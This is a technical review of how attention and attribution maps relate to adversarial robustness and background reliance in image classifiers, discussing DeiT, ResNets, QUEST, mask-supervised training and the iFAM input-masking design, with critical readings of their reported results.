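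| Network | No attack | $\ell_\infty$ attack | $\ell_2$ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S (transformer) | 66.4 | 35.6 | 40.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 68.2 | 36.7 | 15.6 |
| Modified ResNet-50 | 69.9 | 44.0 | 34.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T (convolutional) | 70.7 | 46.2 | 30.6 |

With 1,000 images, the gap between DeiT-S and ResNet-50 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack is within sampling error, and both of the newer convolutional networks did better. DeiT-S has a large lead over ResNet-50 under the $\ell_2$ attack, but another experiment by Croce and Hein suggests a cause other than attention. They took a ResNet-50, which has no attention, and changed its first layer so that it cuts the image into separate patches, as a transformer does. Accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack rose from 16.7 to 35.4 percent.

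### Adversarial training and reliance on backgrounds

Two studies of ResNets seem to contradict the transformer maps. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added noise either to the object or to the background and measured accuracy each time. With $a_{fg}$ for accuracy under noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ for accuracy under noise on the background and $\bar a$ for their mean, relative foreground sensitivity is

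$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg}-a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

If accuracy is 80 percent with a noisy background and 60 percent with a noisy object, the RFS is $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$. A network that scores 75 and 65 percent on the same tests has an RFS of 0.17, so it depends relatively more on the background. Dividing by the largest possible gap allows a fair comparison between networks that tolerate noise well and those that don't.

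Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of the groups tested, much lower than that of ordinary ResNets. They were also among the networks that lost the most accuracy when the researchers painted the backgrounds grey.

In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) followed this up with twenty adversarially trained ResNets, ten trained against $\ell_2$ attacks and ten against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They measured how much accuracy dropped when the background no longer matched the object. On ImageNet-9, a set of ImageNet pictures with exchanged backgrounds, the drop was larger than for ordinary training in nine of the ten $\ell_2$ networks but only five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. On Waterbirds, it was larger in all ten $\ell_2$ networks and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ networks. This is strong evidence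 that $\ell_2$ training increases the drop, but the $\ell_\infty$ counts are about what chance would give.

The same paper explains the difference with a linear model. If the model multiplies its features by weights $\theta$, an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can shift the output by at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_2$ under an $\ell_2$ limit and $\varepsilon\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ under an $\ell_\infty$ limit, where $\lVert\theta\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Suppose a bird's bill and the water behind it always have the same value in training. The model can put all its weight on the bill or split it evenly:

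| Weights (bill, water) | Largest shift, $\ell_2$ attack | Largest shift, $\ell_\infty$ attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | $1.00\,\varepsilon$ | $1.00\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.5, 0.5 | $0.71\,\varepsilon$ | $1.00\,\varepsilon$ |
| 0.5, 0.25 (water signal twice as large) | $0.56\,\varepsilon$ | $0.75\,\varepsilon$ |

The predictions on training images are the same in all three rows. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, relying partly on the water makes the model more robust, because the attacker has to split a perturbation of fixed size between two features. An $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change both features by the full allowed amount, so relying on the water helps only if its signal is larger than the bill's.

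A classifier can become harder to attack by relying on a spurious cue. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi showed this on CIFAR-10 by tinting most images of some classes slightly red and most images of the others slightly green. Accuracy under attack rose as the tint became a better predictor of the class. The test images kept the tint, so the results did not reveal the classifier's reliance on it. The case is artificial, but it shows that high robust accuracy can't replace an audit for spurious cues.

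The transformer maps and the ResNet results are compatible for several reasons. Croce and Hein's DeiT-S was trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, for which the evidence of increased reliance on backgrounds is weakest. Neither ResNet study included an adversarially trained transformer, and transformers may respond differently. The maps also don't measure reliance on the background directly, as noise and background swaps do. Tokens mix information across positions, so a last-layer map that highlights the bird doesn't rule out reliance on the lake.

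Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and object masks was similar on average for all their networks, despite large differences in relative foreground sensitivity (RFS). An auditor with only the maps would have missed the adversarially trained ResNets' greater reliance on backgrounds. Measuring the background gap of the robust DeiT-S would show whether it also relies more on backgrounds, despite its tidy maps.

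### QUEST and attention that spreads out

More recent designs change how a transformer computes its attention weights. In Govindarajan, Sidén and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, the starting point is that the usual dot product between a query and a key grows with the key's length, so one long key can draw attention from every query. QUEST scales all keys to length one:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(Q\bar K^T)$$

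where $\bar K$ contains the scaled keys. For example, let a query of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with a bird's key and 0.5 with the water's key. If the bird's key has length 1 and the water's has length 3, the dot products are 0.9 and 1.5, and the water gets 65 percent of the attention. With both keys at length one, the bird gets 60 percent.

Govindarajan and colleagues tested this on an artificial task with a spurious cue. A small transformer had to find the one unusual vector in a sequence and read off its label. In half of the training sequences, that vector contained a fixed pattern that was easy to spot. When standard attention failed, the keys for the pattern had often grown longer during training, and the model had learned to find only the pattern. QUEST found the general solution more often than the alternatives, but in only 58 percent of runs.

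They then attacked classifiers trained on ImageNet with perturbations of a single grey level. They do not mention adversarial training. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Attack | ViT-Tiny, standard | ViT-Tiny, QUEST | ViT-Small, standard | ViT-Small, QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.50 | 73.33 | 79.6 | 80.2 |
| FGSM | 54.23 | 56.90 | 65.90 | 67.02 |
| PGD | 43.65 | 45.26 | 54.47 | 57.51 |
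| AutoAttack | 26.57 | 27.29 | 38.22 | 40.98 |

For ViT-Tiny, the gain shrinks as the attack gets stronger, from 2.7 points under FGSM to 0.7 under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack gain is slightly smaller than the gain on clean images, so QUEST may have produced a better classifier without making it much harder to fool. The result for ViT-Small is more convincing, because accuracy rises by 2.8 points under AutoAttack and only 0.6 on clean images. These figures are not comparable with those of Croce and Hein, who tested networks with perturbations four times as large.

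QUEST also improved the overlap between the object and a map that combines attention weights with gradients. For the larger ViT-B, the mean IoU rose from 35.5 to 53.5 percent. Accuracy under PGD rose only from 52.6 to 54.6 percent for a ViT-B with the same training recipe, and Govindarajan and colleagues report no result for this size under AutoAttack, which is a stronger attack.

The QUEST paper attributes the method's robustness to spreading attention over the whole object. In a photograph of several macaws, standard attention concentrated on a few of the birds, and the network misclassified the image once noise covered that area. *PatchGuard* (2025), a paper on detecting abnormal images, similarly argues that overly sparse attention makes a transformer easier to attack. Brain scans with more widely spread attention were less vulnerable.

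Whether spreading attention across tokens makes a classifier more robust should depend on the attack. Suppose the attention weights $a_j$ are fixed and sum to 1, each of $n$ tokens has one value, and the attacker changes token $j$'s value by $\delta_j$. The output then shifts by $\sum_j a_j\delta_j$. If the attacker can change only one token, by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest possible shift is $\varepsilon$ when all the attention is on one token and $\varepsilon/n$ when it is spread evenly. Under an $\ell_2$ limit of $\varepsilon$, spreading attention evenly reduces the largest shift from $\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon/\sqrt n$. But if the attacker can change every token by up to $\varepsilon$, as in an $\ell_\infty$ attack, the largest shift is $\varepsilon\sum_j a_j = \varepsilon$ however the weights are distributed. In this simple case, neither focusing on the object nor spreading attention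 over the whole picture protects against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the kind researchers use most often. Any benefit against them has to come from how the attack changes the weights or from what the network has learned to put into the tokens.

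## Training and designing modules that can be checked

A developer whose classifier fails an audit can retrain it with a penalty on attention maps that highlight areas outside the task-relevant region, or rebuild it so that pixels outside a selected region cannot affect the output. Retraining usually produces tidier maps and sometimes a better classifier, but it makes the maps less useful for later audits. Rebuilding provides a guarantee, but it is narrower than it first appears.

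### Training the map towards a mask

Let $A(x)$ be the classifier's map for image $x$ and $R$ the mask of the task-relevant region. Training then minimises

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{class}\big(f(x),y\big) + \lambda\,D\big(A(x),R\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. $D$ measures how far the map $A$ departs from the mask, and $\lambda$ sets how much this counts. $A$ can be a module's attention weights or an attribution map. If the weights sum to one, $D$ can simply be the share of weight outside the mask, so a map with 70 percent of its weight on the lake has $D = 0.7$.

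Yan, Kawahara and Hamarneh (2019), in *Melanoma Recognition via Visual Attention*, trained a melanoma classifier this way. Its attention modules learn together with the rest of the network, and the extra term pulls their weights towards the outline of the lesion or features that dermatologists look for, where annotations of these exist. According to the project page, the refined maps account for the gain in accuracy. That is hard to establish, because the extra term changes the whole network and could improve the maps and the accuracy separately. It also did not make the classifier robust, since Xu and colleagues reduced this same network's accuracy to zero with four steps of PGD. The idea is still current. Donde (2026), in *The Impact of Lesion Focus on the Performance of AI-Based Melanoma Classification*, blames inconsistent focus on the lesion for the limited reliability of such classifiers.

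Drawing outlines is expensive, so *On Guiding Visual Attention with Language Specification* (2022) proposes GALS, a framework that replaces them with text. The developer describes the task in words, such as "a photo of a bird". A pretrained vision-language model, which has learned to match images with text, then produces a Grad-CAM map of where each training image fits the description. This map replaces $R$.

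The description can be the same for every image or name the class. The choice could matter a great deal, because pictures with "waterbird" in the caption mostly show water too. A vision-language model given that word might highlight the lake, and training would then push the classifier towards the spurious cue. Using "bird" for every image seems safer, and comparing the guide maps with a few dozen hand-drawn masks before training would catch the problem.

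*AIM Amending Inherent Interpretability via Self Supervised Masking* (2025) tries to do without boxes, outlines or other guidance. It builds on a finding that networks that depend on spurious features have usually also learned some genuine ones, so training may only need to make the network rely more on the genuine ones.

### Attribution-guided training against attacks

*Explainability-Guided Defense* (Wang, Nayyem and colleagues, 2026) uses maps during training to make a classifier harder to attack. The method starts with an ordinary ResNet-18 and computes LIME explanations of its predictions. It flags a pixel or region as spurious if it has a high LIME score that a reference ResNet-50 does not support, if small changes to it strongly affect the output, or if its score is unstable. The method then masks the flagged features, penalises the network's sensitivity to them, adds FGSM images to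 the training data, and repeats the cycle. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and attack | Baseline | After refinement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.01 | 54.29 | 72.59 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM 0.03 | 21.95 | 50.05 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD 0.01 | 44.06 | 71.41 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM 0.01 | 30.41 | 43.55 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD 0.01 | 23.06 | 41.96 |

These are large gains, but the explanations may have contributed little to them. Adversarial training alone can have an effect at least this large, as it did in Wu and colleagues' experiments. Wang, Nayyem and colleagues don't report results for a network trained with the FGSM images but without the LIME steps, which they would need to support their claim.

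The results on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with noise, blur and other damage, are also odd. The baseline averaged 70.30 percent accuracy on these images under FGSM at 0.01, above its 54.29 percent on undamaged images, even though damaged images should be harder to classify. Perhaps the networks had trained on other damaged copies of the test photographs.

They also derive a lower bound on the perturbation an attacker needs. They divide the classification margin by the size of the gradient, after setting the gradient to zero at every flagged pixel. But an attacker can still change those pixels. Suppose the margin is 1, the gradient's absolute values at the unflagged pixels add up to 1, and each of 1,000 flagged pixels has a gradient of 0.001. If the competing score is constant and the network is linear, changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ can lower the margin by $\varepsilon(1 + 1000\cdot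 0.001) = 2\varepsilon$. A perturbation of 0.5 is therefore enough to reach the decision boundary, while the formula gives a minimum of 1.

Wang, Uddin and colleagues' *Explainability-Driven Defense* (2025) uses Grad-CAM maps from a ResNet-50 to remove or blur the less important parts of the training images, then retrains a small network on the edited images without adversarial training. The paper reports that blurring "significantly improves robustness against PGD attacks". On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from zero to about 10 percent for every perturbation size from 0.02 to 0.10, and on CIFAR-100 from almost zero to about 1 percent. Random guessing among 10 and 100 classes would give the same scores. A network that gave every image the same label would also score this at any perturbation size, and the flat results suggest something close to that.

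Both methods also rely on a ResNet-50 to identify the relevant features. The standard ResNet-50 that Singla and Feizi tested depended on the water to recognise a drake, and a reference network with that fault would pass it on.

### Why a trained map is weaker evidence

Training a map to look right creates a problem for anyone who later wants to use it as evidence, because the network can reduce $D$ without relying any less on the background. Suppose an image has two positions, with the value $b$ at the bird and $l$ at the lake. The attention weights are 0.3 and 0.7, so the output is

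$$0.3\,b + 0.7\,l$$

and $D$ is 0.7. Earlier layers mix information across positions, so they could learn to store the whole sum $0.3b + 0.7l$ at the bird's position. The module could then give that position a weight of 1 and the lake a weight of 0. The output would be the same as before for every image, and so would the classification loss, but $D$ would fall to zero. The map would be perfect and the classifier would still follow the lake.

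This can happen without anyone intending it, because gradient descent lowers the total loss in whatever way is easiest, and moving information may be easier than learning to recognise birds.

Even if the network doesn't take this route, the map loses much of its value as evidence. In an invented example, 90 percent of classifiers that use the bird and 30 percent of those that use the lake have maps that highlight the bird when trained without the extra term. An auditor who thinks both kinds of classifier equally likely and sees such a map can be 75 percent confident that the classifier uses the bird. If training with the extra term raises those figures to 99 and 90 percent, the auditor can be only 52 percent confident. Any training that improves the maps of bad classifiers will have this effect.

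Yan, Kawahara and Hamarneh trained some of their models to match lesion outlines and then judged the attention maps by their overlap with lesion outlines. A high score on new images shows that the modules learned to find lesions, but it doesn't show that the models use those lesions for the diagnosis.

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) provides the best evidence that better attribution maps do not always mean better generalisation. It compared several ways of training networks to ignore whatever lies outside an expert's mask. The training improved accuracy when the test data differed from the training data, but how well a method corrected the attribution maps did not correspond strongly to how well the network generalised. Mask supervision can therefore be worth doing even though the resulting maps are a poor measure of whether it worked. The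 paper suggests that the cause of poor generalisation may not always lie in a particular part of the image, which fits the earlier cases of blur and coloured digits.

### Testing on held-out interventions

An auditor can get independent evidence by changing the image in ways that training did not use and measuring the effect on the decision. For the melanoma classifier, the auditor could move a lesion onto another patient's skin, add or remove a ruler, or cover the whole lesion. A classifier that still predicts melanoma with the lesion covered is relying on something other than the lesion. None of these tests uses the attention map, so training the map cannot by itself produce a good result.

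Ordinary test accuracy is no substitute for checking the attention module. *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias* proposes training with layer-wise relevance propagation and points out that randomly splitting one dataset gives the test images the same background biases as the training images.

The interventions also have to be new to the network. If the developer trained with exchanged backgrounds, the auditor needs backgrounds from another source, and preferably another kind of cue too. The auditor should then compare the network with the same network trained without the map term. If exchanging the background changes 20 percent of predictions without the term and 5 percent with it, the training has reduced the reliance on backgrounds, whatever the maps look like. If the figure is 20 percent for both networks, the training has improved the maps without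 reducing that reliance.

### Making the rest of the image unavailable

Some recent designs change how attention works without ruling out the background. *Inhibited Self-Attention* (2026) modifies a vision transformer to give less attention to background patches, and its example maps are more concentrated on the object than those of a standard transformer. Darcet and colleagues found that background tokens in a transformer can hold information about the object, so a map on the background may still reflect the object. The paper's example of a standard transformer that classified a cat correctly without attending to the cat therefore doesn't establish its claim that the standard transformer often relies on shortcuts.

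*Inherently Faithful Attention Maps for Vision Transformers* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) presents iFAM, a two-stage system that removes the background before the classifier can mix it with the rest of the image. A selector processes the whole image and determines which patches to keep. A second transformer then starts again from the original image and classifies it using only those patches.

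Most earlier methods apply the selection late. With $h_i$ for the feature vector at position $i$, $s_i$ for a selection of 0 or 1 and $N$ positions, a typical late mask gives

$$z = \frac1N\sum_i s_i\,h_i$$

By the network's last layers, the receptive field of each $h_i$ can cover the whole photograph. Setting $s_i = 0$ over the lake therefore removes the vectors at the lake's position, but not any information about the lake in the bird's vector.

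Suppose positive values count as evidence for a waterbird, and the image shows a landbird ($-1$) beside a lake ($+2$). If the feature at the bird's position is 60 percent bird and 40 percent lake, a late mask that keeps only that position gives $0.6\cdot(-1) + 0.4\cdot 2 = 0.2$, so the classifier predicts a waterbird. If the mask is applied before the features mix, it removes the lake, and the result is $-1$, a landbird.

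In iFAM, the mask acts inside every self-attention layer of the second stage:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d}} + M\right)V$$

The entry $M_{ij}$ is 0 when the selector kept both patch $i$ and patch $j$, and $-\infty$ when it removed either of them. The exponential of $-\infty$ is zero, so kept patches receive no information from removed ones. A soft mask, with weights such as 0.01 instead of 0, would let a little information through, and later layers could amplify it.

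The selector needs only class labels for training. It is an existing method, PDiscoFormer, that divides each image into a background and $K$ object parts, such as a bird's head or wing. All classes share the same set of parts. Aniraj and colleagues merge the parts into one binary mask. A binary choice has no useful gradient, so during training they compute the output with the hard mask and the gradients with a soft version of it. They also drop parts at random so that the classifier cannot depend on any single part.

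### Results under changed backgrounds

The clearest comparison of early and late masking uses CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species. All the networks in the table are transformers of the same size that started from DINOv2 and were trained on ordinary bird photographs. The last column gives their accuracy in percent on the same species with artificial backgrounds.

| Network | Ordinary backgrounds | Artificial backgrounds |
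|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no mask | 91.6 | 68.4 |
| Human-drawn mask, applied late | 90.7 | 74.8 |
| Human-drawn mask, applied to the input | 91.4 | 88.8 |
| PDiscoFormer, 8 parts (learned, late) | 88.8 | 76.8 |
| iFAM, 8 parts (learned, input) | 90.4 | 86.2 |

The networks in rows two and three have equally good masks, but the one with the late mask loses about 16 points on artificial backgrounds, while the one with the early mask loses less than 3. Both would get a perfect overlap score, so that score could not be used to distinguish them.

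On two smaller tasks, the gain depends on the settings. In MetaShift, the classifier has to tell cats from dogs. Most of the dogs in the training images are outdoors, while all the test images are indoors. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Network | Waterbirds | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, no mask | 95.8 | 76.8 |
| PDiscoFormer, best number of parts | 87.4 | 83.6 |
| iFAM, best number of parts | 97.0 | 88.6 |
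| iFAM, worst number of parts | 95.8 | 78.8 |

Aniraj and colleagues say that iFAM effectively halves the error on Waterbirds, from 6 to 3 percent, compared with an earlier published method. But their own fine-tuned transformer, which used no mask, had an error of only 4.2 percent. iFAM's advantage on MetaShift is larger but less certain, since the result also varied with the rate at which they dropped parts. Rates of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 gave accuracies of 86.0, 82.0, 88.6 and 84.3 percent. These results show no steady trend, and differences of a few points may come from chance in training.

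The gain also seems to come more from masking early than from using binary masks. Switching to soft masks lowered iFAM's accuracy by only 0.4 points on artificial backgrounds and 2.3 on MetaShift, whereas removing the second stage lowered it by 10.1 and 13.1 points. Binary masks are still useful because the guarantee holds only for them.

### What a strict mask leaves open

A mask cannot remove a cue that lies inside the selected region. When iFAM used eight parts on MetaShift, one of them consistently covered indoor furnishings, so the classifier received the spurious cue along with the animal. On chest X-rays, drainage tubes often indicate a collapsed lung that doctors have already treated. One of iFAM's parts covered the centre of the chest, where tubes appear but collapsed lungs rarely do.

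This design helps with repair because an auditor who removes a part knows that the second stage no longer receives it. Removing the suspicious part and the patches that matched their part poorly raised worst-group accuracy on MetaShift by up to 4.2 points and worst-group AU-ROC on the X-rays by 3.1 points. With PDiscoFormer, the same steps gained at most 1.3 and 0.1 points, presumably because its late features still carried traces of what was removed. Aniraj and colleagues found the faulty parts by dropping each part in turn and measuring worst-group performance. An auditor without group labels would have to recognise the faulty parts by eye.

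The choice of region can also carry information. The selector receives the whole photograph, including the lake, so it could learn to keep the entire bird when there is water in the picture and only the head and body when there is land. Every kept patch would lie on the bird, but the second stage could infer the background from whether the wings are missing. Aniraj and colleagues mention that earlier methods of this kind risk encoding the class in the selection pattern. Sharing parts across classes and dropping them at random probably makes such an encoding harder to learn, though Aniraj and colleagues do not test for it directly.

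The claim that only attended regions influence iFAM's prediction is therefore too strong for the system as a whole, though it holds for the second stage once the mask is fixed. On ImageNet-9, iFAM lost 2.4 points when the background came from a random class instead of the object's own, compared with 6.0 points for a plain DINOv2 transformer. With a perfect selector and no background in the mask, the loss should be about zero.

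Two runs can separate the routes by which the background affects the decision. The auditor first replaces everything outside the mask while keeping the mask fixed. This should leave the second stage's output unchanged, so any change indicates a fault in the implementation. The auditor then lets the selector choose a new mask for the altered image. Any change in the decision now comes from the selection, either because the new mask admits part of the background or because its shape is different.

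The overlap between the region iFAM selects and the bird's outline is a poor guide to accuracy. On artificial backgrounds, increasing the number of parts from four to sixteen raised the overlap (IoU) from 63.7 to 70.2 percent, but accuracy only rose from 86.1 to 86.2 percent.

### Costs and permissible conclusions

Training the attention map with masks requires someone to outline the relevant region in many training images. Language guidance needs a sentence and a suitable vision-language model, while iFAM needs only class labels. Deep Attention Reweighting also avoids masks, but it requires a small set of images in which the cue doesn't predict the label.

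Outlines can be worth the effort of drawing them. Despite its guarantee, iFAM did worse on the chest X-rays than an earlier network trained with segmentation masks. That network, which Aniraj and colleagues cite, had an AU-ROC of 93.3 percent on average and 82.0 percent on the images without tubes. iFAM had 92.1 and 65.9 percent, or 91.1 and 69.0 percent after they removed the suspicious part and patches. They compare their result with the 72.0 percent of a network trained on bounding boxes, which makes the gap look smaller.

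Input masking otherwise reduces accuracy only slightly. On ordinary bird photographs, iFAM was 1.2 points less accurate than the fine-tuned transformer. iFAM needs more computation, an estimated 22.8 billion operations per image compared with 17.5 billion for a single transformer. That estimate assumes that the second stage skips the removed patches, about 70 percent of the image. The speeds that Aniraj and colleagues measured do not include this saving.

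For a classifier with a trained map, an auditor may use the map to choose where to intervene, but should use the results of the interventions to judge what the classifier relies on. With a strict input mask, the auditor may conclude from the design that the second stage used nothing outside the kept patches. The auditor can't tell from the design which of the kept patches mattered, because they still exchange information with each other. To find out whether the classifier used the bird's bill or the ring on its leg, the auditor would have to remove one of them and run the second stage again.
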